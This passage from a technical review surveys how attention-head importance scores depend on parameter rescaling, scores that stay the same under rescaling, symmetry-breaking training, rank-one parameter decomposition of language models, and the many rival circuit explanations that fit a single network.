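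In privacy-preserving training, clipping limits each example's influence by shrinking its gradient if the norm exceeds a threshold. Kim set the threshold at the median norm before rescaling and kept it there afterwards. Most of the changed clipping decisions probably reflect a general increase in the norms, because in a separate series on DistilBERT the ranking of examples by gradient norm hardly changed even under strong rescaling (the mean rank correlation was 0.998). Resetting the threshold to the new median would therefore lead to far fewer changes.

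The most striking result came from ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Kim rescaled the query-key pairs in every layer, ranked all 144 heads before and after, and tested the effect of deleting the 22 lowest-scoring heads in each ranking. The two sets shared 18 heads. Deleting the set chosen before rescaling reduced accuracy from 95.18% to 50.92%, while deleting the set chosen afterward reduced it only to 94.84%. The first set included every head in the last layer, while the second left two of them in place. The rescaling was arbitrary and only happened to produce a better choice of heads.

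This was the largest gap in 14 audits of its kind. When Kim deleted only the three lowest-scoring heads in a single layer, the two choices never differed by more than 1.47 percentage points. Deleting different sets of components can also do equally little damage. In six LoRA adapters, the lists of components to delete typically shared only about 60% of their entries, but the median difference in accuracy was 0.34 points on one task and zero on the other.

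Recomputing the scores during pruning does not remove the problem. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) introduces a pruning method based on gradient norms and argues that scores need updating after each deletion because the gradients shift. Kim tested this on RoBERTa with four rounds of seven deletions, recomputing the gradients each time. When the lowest-scoring heads were deleted, the original and rescaled models shared only 9 of 28 deletions, though their accuracies were close, at 89.22% and 89.95%. Deleting the highest-scoring heads instead gave accuracies of 68.63% and 82.11%.

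### Scores that survive rescaling

The most direct remedy is to replace a head's output with zero and measure how much the logits change. The result is normally the same across the orbit, but the method requires running the model once for each head.

Two cheaper remedies keep the gradients and correct for scale. *Balancing* first rescales each pair until its two matrices have equal norms, which for queries and keys means choosing $c = \sqrt{\lVert W_Q \rVert / \lVert W_K \rVert}$. All rescaled copies of a head have the same balanced form, so they receive the same score. *Path normalization* multiplies each gradient norm by the norm of the matrix it belongs to:

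$$\sqrt{\lVert W_Q \rVert^2 \lVert \nabla_{W_Q} L \rVert^2 + \lVert W_K \rVert^2 \lVert \nabla_{W_K} L \rVert^2}.$$

Rescaling multiplies one factor in each product by $c$ and divides the other by $c$, so the products do not change. A rotation inside the head also leaves both scores unchanged because it preserves norms, but a change of basis that stretches some coordinates more than others can change them.

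The *quotient score* is unaffected by any invertible change of basis. Let $M$ be the product of the two matrices and $Z$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $M$. The score is the norm of the part of $Z$ along which small changes to the two matrices can move $M$:

$$\lVert P_1 Z + Z P_2 - P_1 Z P_2 \rVert,$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ project onto the column space and row space of $M$. Kim shows how to compute it from the ordinary gradients, without forming $Z$. The score treats the head as a whole and gives no ranking of its individual coordinates. It also assumes that the loss depends on the two matrices only through $M$. With RoPE, this holds for values and outputs but not for queries and keys.

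These scores can disagree. Suppose the two matrices of each head are single numbers, and $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to their product. The table shows squared scores for two heads with the same values of $a$ and $b$ as before.

| | Weights | $g$ | Raw | Balanced | Path-normalized | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First head | $1,\ 1$ | $1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First head, rescaled | $\tfrac13,\ 3$ | $1$ | 9.11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
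| Second head | $4,\ 4$ | $\tfrac12$ | 8 | 8 | 128 | 0.25 |

Only the raw score changes when the first head is rescaled. But the quotient score ranks the first head higher, while the balanced and path-normalized scores rank the second higher. The quotient score measures how fast the loss changes when the product changes by a small fixed amount. The path-normalized score also depends on the size of the product, so it is a better guide to the effect of reducing the product to zero. Invariance does not determine which score measures importance, so the choice has to depend on the decision the score will inform.

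An invariant score can also lead to a bad choice because it is a gradient, which describes the effect of small changes, and deleting a head is a large change. In the RoBERTa experiment, balancing caused both copies to lose the same low-scoring heads, but accuracy ended at 88.24%, slightly below both unbalanced runs. Kim likewise warns that balancing the ELECTRA model removes the disagreement but doesn't guarantee a good choice.

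Some widely used scores already avoid the problem with rescaling. The switch score of Michel and colleagues acts on a head's output, which rescaling does not change. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* takes the inner product of a head's activation and the gradient with respect to it. If a change of basis $B$ turns the activation $h$ into $Bh$, it turns the gradient $u$ into $B^{-\top}u$, and

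$$(Bh)^\top (B^{-\top} u) = h^\top u,$$

so this inner product survives every change of basis. Taking the absolute value of each coordinate's product before adding them up would lose that property, although the score would still survive rescaling.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling can also arbitrarily reorder ReLU neurons ranked by activation variance, and that multiplying the variance by the squared norm of the outgoing weights prevents this. Pruning by weight magnitude is also sensitive to rescaling. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a pruning criterion that instead measures each weight's contribution to whole paths through the network. On ResNets trained on ImageNet, it only matched the accuracy of magnitude pruning.

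### Trained models are already nearly balanced

Engineers usually compute these scores on a trained model without rescaling it first. If training always produced nearly balanced weights, the raw scores would be close to those computed after balancing, and the other copies on the orbit would matter little in practice.

Kim's own measurements support this objection. In eight public checkpoints, balancing the pairs required scales between $0.837$ and $1.077$. The most extreme of these scales changes the squared score of a head with $a = b$ by only about 6%. Three epochs of fine-tuning DistilBERT did not noticeably change the imbalance. This is expected in theory, because under idealized gradient descent the difference between the two squared norms stays constant, so matrices that start out small and balanced stay close to balance. When the highest-scoring heads were deleted in the RoBERTa experiment,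 the balanced model and the original both finished at 68.63%, while the strongly rescaled copy finished at 82.11%.

Kim replies that much milder rescaling also changes decisions. With scales between $0.5$ and $2$, on average between 56% and 79% of the top three heads stayed the same, depending on the model and task. On paraphrase recognition, deleting the lowest-scoring 15% of RoBERTa's heads gave accuracies that differed by 17.89 points. On film reviews, the difference was under half a point. In GPT-2 models, where perplexity started at about 46, deleting the lowest-scoring heads gave perplexities that differed by less than 1, but deleting the highest-scoring heads gave differences of 8.68 and 18.27.

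These results weaken the objection but do not refute it, because the mild range is still several times wider than the imbalance in the checkpoints (a doubling, compared with an adjustment of 8% or 16%). Settling the question would require comparing the raw and balanced rankings of many unmodified checkpoints, not auditing artificially rescaled copies.

A stronger reply is that some models are changed after training. Kim points to compression tools that equalize the ranges of weights in neighbouring layers, or shift scale from activations into weights, before storing a model in fewer bits. A gradient score computed afterwards depends on a rescaling chosen for efficiency. The size of the effect depends on the tool. For example, the rotation in SliceGPT does not change gradient norms, since rotations preserve length, but merging the normalization gains into the weights beforehand does. Kim did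 not audit models that had gone through these tools, so it is unclear how often they would change which heads get deleted.

The any-ranking theorem can be checked by hand and doesn't depend on these measurements. The experimental results come from a single-author preprint, and no independent replication appears to have been published. The audits cover only fairly small models, the largest with 1.1 billion parameters. In an unmodified checkpoint, the raw ranking may be close to the balanced one, but an engineer can easily balance the weights and check.

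## Descriptions of weights that do not depend on the basis

An importance score ranks attention heads but does not describe what they compute, even after balancing has removed the score's dependence on scale. Fuller descriptions can also be the same for every equivalent copy of a head. The simplest use products of weight matrices, in which the arbitrary internal coordinates cancel.

### Products of weight matrices

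Elhage, Nanda and colleagues interpreted an attention head through two products, $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, instead of its four separate matrices. Changes of basis inside the head cancel in both products, as shown earlier, but a rotation $Q$ of the residual stream does not:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(W_Q Q^\top)^\top (W_K Q^\top) &= Q\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,Q^\top,\\
(Q W_O)(W_V Q^\top) &= Q\,(W_O W_V)\,Q^\top.
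\end{aligned}
$$

The entries of both products therefore still depend on the basis of the residual stream.

For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and the query-key product has a single nonzero entry. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the first matrix, the score depends only on the first coordinate of each vector. This is not true of the second matrix, but both have singular values $1$ and $0$, so in either copy the head compares the two vectors along only one direction.

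To identify that direction without coordinates, one can multiply the product by the token embeddings on both sides. If the columns of $E$ are the embeddings and $M$ is the query-key product, the rotated copy gives

$$(QE)^\top (Q M Q^\top)(QE) = E^\top M E.$$

Entry $(a, b)$ of this table is the score between a query from token $a$ and a key from token $b$, up to the factor $\sqrt{d_h}$. Similarly, $U W_O W_V E$ gives the change in each logit from attending to each token. The rows and columns of both tables stand for tokens instead of coordinates, and every copy on the orbit has the same tables.

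These tables cover only the direct route from the embeddings. Inserting an earlier head's value-output product, as in $E^\top M\, W_O W_V\, E$, includes the effect of that head, and the rotations cancel here too. But the number of such products grows quickly with depth, and they do not extend through MLP layers, where an activation function separates the matrices. Normalization also rescales each vector by an amount that depends on the input, and RoPE requires a separate table for each distance between tokens.

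François and Ravera go further and propose building the computation itself out of such invariants. For example, if the rows of $X$ are the token vectors of a text, the matrix of dot products $XX^\top$ stays the same when the stream rotates, so a model could work with these dot products instead of the vectors. They also sketch a form of training whose updates never move along an orbit. The proposal is mathematical and has no experiments. They acknowledge that a full transformer, with its normalization and activation functions, has less symmetry than the idealized modules they analyse.

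### Training that fixes the axes

Training a model so that one basis differs from the others can also make coordinates meaningful. Lim and colleagues did this for neurons by fixing some of their weights. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) does it for attention heads, where the symmetry is a rotation.

Their first aim was to improve the optimizer Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which treats training as motion without friction and needs less memory than Adam. In physics, rotational symmetry implies that angular momentum is conserved. Rotating an attention head's query and key matrices together doesn't change the loss, so by the same mathematics they can keep rotating during training. Because the energy is fixed, this leaves less motion for reducing the loss. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the rotations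 account for only 580,608 directions in weight space, about 0.5% of the total.

The remedy works as follows.

1. For each training batch, draw random vectors $b_Q$ and $b_V$.
2. Add $b_Q$ to the queries and $b_V$ to the values. Training does not adjust either vector.
3. After training, replace the random vectors by their means. For $b_Q$ the mean is $0.5$ in every coordinate.

With a single fixed vector, all rotations around it would still be symmetries, so the vectors have to vary during training. Learned biases would not break the symmetry either, because they can rotate along with the weights.

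Silverstein and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 500 million tokens of text. The table gives the lower validation loss of two seeds.

| Optimizer | Standard attention | With random biases |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |

AdamW got worse, and it is the only one of the four optimizers that does not even approximately preserve the rotation symmetry. ECD's gain also depended on the activation function. These models used PReLU, a ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs. With the more common GELU, standard attention already reached a loss of 3.17, and the biases lowered it by only about 0.03.

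The biases also add a term to the attention score that one can interpret:

$$(q_i + b_Q)^\top k_j = q_i^\top k_j + b_Q^\top k_j.$$

After the softmax, the last term becomes a factor $\exp(b_Q^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_h})$ that depends only on the token being attended to. A head can therefore learn to favour some tokens whatever the query is. To see which ones, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the mean of $b_Q$ and the key of every token in the vocabulary. For random directions, the highest similarity should be about 0.58. In ECD models trained with both biases, the top-scoring tokens averaged 0.73, and 97% of the heads exceeded 0.58.

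One head in the first layer favoured words that open a sentence, such as "Considering", "Given" and "Assuming", and suppressed word fragments such as "oll" and "arn". The heads favoured sentence openers in all 12 comparisons and suppressed encoding errors in 11. The effect on 14 logic puzzles was inconsistent, with an average gain of 4.8 percentage points and a standard deviation of 8.8. Models whose heads favoured punctuation tended to gain more, but the correlation of 0.72 comes from only 11 models.

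The dot product $b_Q^\top k_j$ is a better quantity to report than the cosine, because the cosine depends on the basis inside the head, just as the cosines between keys do. An ordinary learned query bias contributes the same term, so interpreting that term does not strictly require a broken symmetry. The analysis covers only one direction per head and does not show that the other 63 became interpretable. For layers after the first, it uses token embeddings instead of the full residual stream.

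Sparse-weight training, used in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, favours particular axes in a different way. Reordering or rescaling coordinates preserves the number of zero weights, but a rotation usually does not, as in the earlier example of a head rotated by 45 degrees. A model that must keep most of its weights at zero therefore cannot use an arbitrary basis, even in spaces where a dense model could.

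The sparse model still has dense copies that compute the same function, but the copy with the most zeros can serve as the representative of the orbit, much as balancing picks out the copy with equal norms. If that copy is unique up to reordering and rescaling, the statement "this connection is zero in the sparsest copy" is a claim about the whole orbit. Training is not guaranteed to find the sparsest copy. Sparsity and random biases also have to be part of training, so they do not directly explain a dense model that already exists.

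### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

Parameter decomposition looks for pieces that add up to the weights of an already trained model, each of which carries out one part of the computation. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread over many neurons and layers, but together they form one vector in weight space. Subtracting that vector should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

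Attribution-based parameter decomposition adjusts a set of components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each with as many entries as the whole weight vector, to reduce three losses.

1. **Faithfulness.** Add up all the components and compute the mean squared difference from the network's weights.
2. **Minimality.** For a given input, use gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. Run the network with only the $k$ highest-scoring components and penalize any difference from the original output.
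3. **Simplicity.** Penalize the rank of each active component's matrices. A matrix of rank one has the form $uv^\top$, so it detects a single direction $v$ and writes along a single direction $u$. Rank changes in jumps, so the method instead penalizes $\sum_m \lambda_m^p$, where the $\lambda_m$ are the singular values and $p$ is between $0$ and $1$.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and a third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all three with a small error, but scaling it to larger models remained difficult.

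Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, replaces the fixed number $k$ and the gradient estimates. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) describes the procedure and extends it to transformers.

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$.
2. Train a small auxiliary network to give each piece a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between $0$ and $1$ for the input $x$. An importance of $0$ means that one can remove the piece without affecting the output.
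3. Draw a random number $m_c$ between $g_c(x)$ and $1$ for each piece, and run the model with $\sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top$ in place of $W$.
4. Penalize differences between this output and the original one, and also penalize large importances.

They first applied it to a two-layer transformer trained to find the earlier occurrence of a special token and output the token that came after it. The query and key matrices in both layers and the value matrix in the first each needed only one piece. The value matrix in the second layer needed 11, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model's outputs closely matched the original's, but its attention in the first layer differed noticeably.

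Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Removing one or two rank-one directions from the first MLP layer sharply lowered the probability of the correct sport for one athlete and barely changed it for the other. After the golf edit, the model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous golfer. They note that earlier work had edited facts at places where the network does not store them, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored.

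### A language model in rank-one pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It minimizes a weighted sum of five losses:

- **Stochastic reconstruction** measures how far the output moves when the multipliers $m_c$ are random, as before.
- **Adversarial reconstruction** measures the same change after gradient ascent has chosen the most damaging multipliers between $g_c(x)$ and $1$.
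- **Importance minimality** penalizes large importances.
- **Frequency minimality** adds a penalty for pieces that are important on many inputs. It discourages the method from merging two mechanisms into one rank-one matrix.
- **The remainder loss** penalizes the squared size of $\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, the part of the weights that the pieces leave out.

The adversarial loss detects pieces that only seem unnecessary. If one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the output the same, but removing only one changes it. The method therefore has to treat both as important.

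The researchers decomposed 24 matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which remained in use. An average token position needed 205 of them. The table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model itself had the same loss.

| Pieces in use (without the remainder) | Validation loss | Equivalent training compute |
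|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

By this measure, a description that uses only the important pieces omits much of what the model learned late in training. It also has limited resistance to adversarial removal. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance is not necessarily desirable.

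Many of the pieces activated on recognizable kinds of text, and those in attention layers typically spanned several heads. For example, one query piece in the second layer (layer 1 in the paper's numbering) activates on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and together with a particular key piece it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Describing each head separately would split this computation. The researchers also hand-edited the weights behind the model's predictions about emotions, with predictable effects.

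Transcoders are a competing approach that trains a simpler network to imitate each MLP layer. When each method was trained in its standard way, the decomposition lost less accuracy than transcoders with the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objective, although the decomposition's results still depended less on how it was tested.

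### A derivation: which losses depend on the coordinates

A short derivation shows which of these losses would be the same for an equivalent copy of the model. The parameter symmetries considered here replace each weight matrix $W$ by $SWT$, where $S$ and $T$ are invertible matrices that reorder, rescale or rotate coordinates. If $W = \sum_c P_c$, then

$$SWT = \sum_c S P_c T, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(S P_c T) = \mathrm{rank}(P_c).$$

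An exact decomposition of one copy therefore gives an exact decomposition of every other copy, with the same ranks. Removing pieces also has the same effect, because

$$\sum_c m_c\, S P_c T = S \Big( \sum_c m_c P_c \Big) T.$$

The symmetry that relates the two full networks also relates the reduced ones. These symmetries preserve the function for any weights, so the reduced networks give the same output. Both reconstruction losses stay the same for given importances, even when an adversary chooses the multipliers. The gradient estimates in the attribution-based method also stay the same, since the derivative of the output along a component is the same in both copies.

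The size of the remainder generally changes, because $\lVert S \Delta T \rVert$ equals $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ for every $\Delta$ only if $S$ and $T$ preserve lengths, up to factors that cancel. In the $|x|$ network, if a decomposition accounts for $0.9$ of the first neuron's incoming weight of $1$, the squared error is $0.01$. In the equivalent copy with an incoming weight of $10$, the corresponding decomposition accounts for $9$ and the squared error is $1$, although both decompositions compute $0.9x$ for positive $x$.

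The substitute for rank has the same weakness. If a component contains one incoming and one outgoing weight of $1$ and $p = \tfrac12$, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. Rescaling the weights to $4$ and $\tfrac14$ raises the penalty to $2 + \tfrac12 = 2.5$, although both matrices still have rank one.

| Quantity | Reordering | Rescaling coordinates | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces add up exactly to the weights | same | same | same |
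| Rank of each piece | same | same | same |
| Effect of removing pieces | same | same | same |
| Squared size of the remainder | same | changes | same |
| Sum of powers of singular values | same | changes | same |
| Number of nonzero weights | same | same | changes |

Each perfect decomposition has a counterpart in every copy, but a training run that trades several losses against each other may find different decompositions in different copies. For the 67-million-parameter model, this risk is mainly in the attention layers. The model's smooth activation function rules out rescaling individual neurons. Rotating the residual stream does not change the size of the remainder, but stretching the values inside a head does. One could measure the effect by stretching the heads of a trained model, decomposing it again and comparing the pieces.

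The importances raise a similar issue, because an auxiliary network has to predict them. If its input is the number $v_c^\top h$, where $h$ is the vector entering the matrix, a change of basis does not affect the prediction, because the changes in $h$ and $v_c$ cancel. If its input is $h$ itself, the auxiliary network would also have to change to keep the prediction the same.

### Many explanations of one set of weights

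Independence of the basis does not make a decomposition unique. The two-dimensional identity matrix, for instance, is a sum of rank-one pieces in many ways:

$$I = e_1 e_1^\top + e_2 e_2^\top = r_1 r_1^\top + r_2 r_2^\top,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the coordinate axes and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the same axes rotated by 45 degrees. If every input lies along $e_1$ or $e_2$, the first decomposition needs one piece per input and the second needs two, so minimality selects the first. If the inputs point in all directions, minimality gives no reason to prefer either.

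Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted rival explanations in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons. They tested every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections, and found 85 that still gave the right answers after the rest of the network was deleted. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each neuron. The circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

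They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing those neurons had the same effect as changing the corresponding steps of the algorithm. Both algorithms matched, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from 2 to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

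All these explanations concern a single set of weights, so parameter symmetries cannot be the cause. Méloux and colleagues also excluded trivial variants, such as those that swap the labels 0 and 1.

### Circuits in pretrained models

Researchers usually define a circuit in a language model as a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. Deleting such a connection has the same effect whatever basis is used inside a head or in the residual stream, so these circuits pass the invariance test, but they can still be inconsistent with each other.

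A common test case is GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for subgraphs that perform the task when all other connections are set to zero. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, whereas two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 connections. Both subgraphs solved the task with 100% accuracy. Even a subgraph with three connections worked, and for each of the three, the researchers could find alternative subgraphs that avoided it.

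These results show that several subgraphs are sufficient for the task, but not that the full model uses each of them in normal operation. Deleting only the first subgraph reduced accuracy to 46.2%, about the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the 1,289 connections in the second subgraph remained. Whether a subgraph performs the task therefore depends on which other connections are present.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked how much a circuit depends on the analyst's choices. He varied seven choices on the same model and task, including the search method, the way of deleting connections and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, such as "early layers, distributed". Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour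 to the early layers, and the second most common attributed it to the late layers.

Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, statements that referred only to layers differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random sets of connections. Many of the circuits were also poor explanations. About a third had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size, compared with 50% for guessing. The study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task. It shows that commonly used settings can lead to contradictory statements, but not that equally good circuits contradict each other as often.

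Similar alternatives appear among single neurons, whose axes the activation function fixes. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave three language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. He then replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from the first-step question, who the main character is. This often changed the preferred answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". For each question, he tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

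Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for this comparison after seeing some of the data. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with values from other questions had almost no effect, so there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular city.

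### Accepting several explanations

One response is that explanations do not have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. For readers who want uniqueness, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation.

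Chen and colleagues likewise regard each circuit as one of many valid realizations. On this view, researchers can conclude that a circuit can perform a task, but not that it is the mechanism for that task.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that different circuits may be samples of the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. Some circuits came from texts made of common tokens and others from texts made of rare ones. The circuits' connections differed between kinds of text, and repeated searches on the same kind of text also gave different circuits. But connections specific to one kind of text also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least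 99% of the circuits' performance.

They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. In six models, deleting components had already confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, and the tests detected this. The results also depended on how a circuit was defined. Keeping all outgoing connections of every selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

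Mahale argues that his own circuits are not interchangeable in this way. Pairs of them gave the same answer, whether right or wrong, on 60% of examples, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracies. But the two studies used different models, tasks and standards for what counts as a circuit, and many of his circuits hardly performed the task. Agreement between circuits that perform well is a better test of equivalence.

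Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. They also recommend testing each circuit on inputs from the other conditions before interpreting a structural difference as a difference in mechanism.
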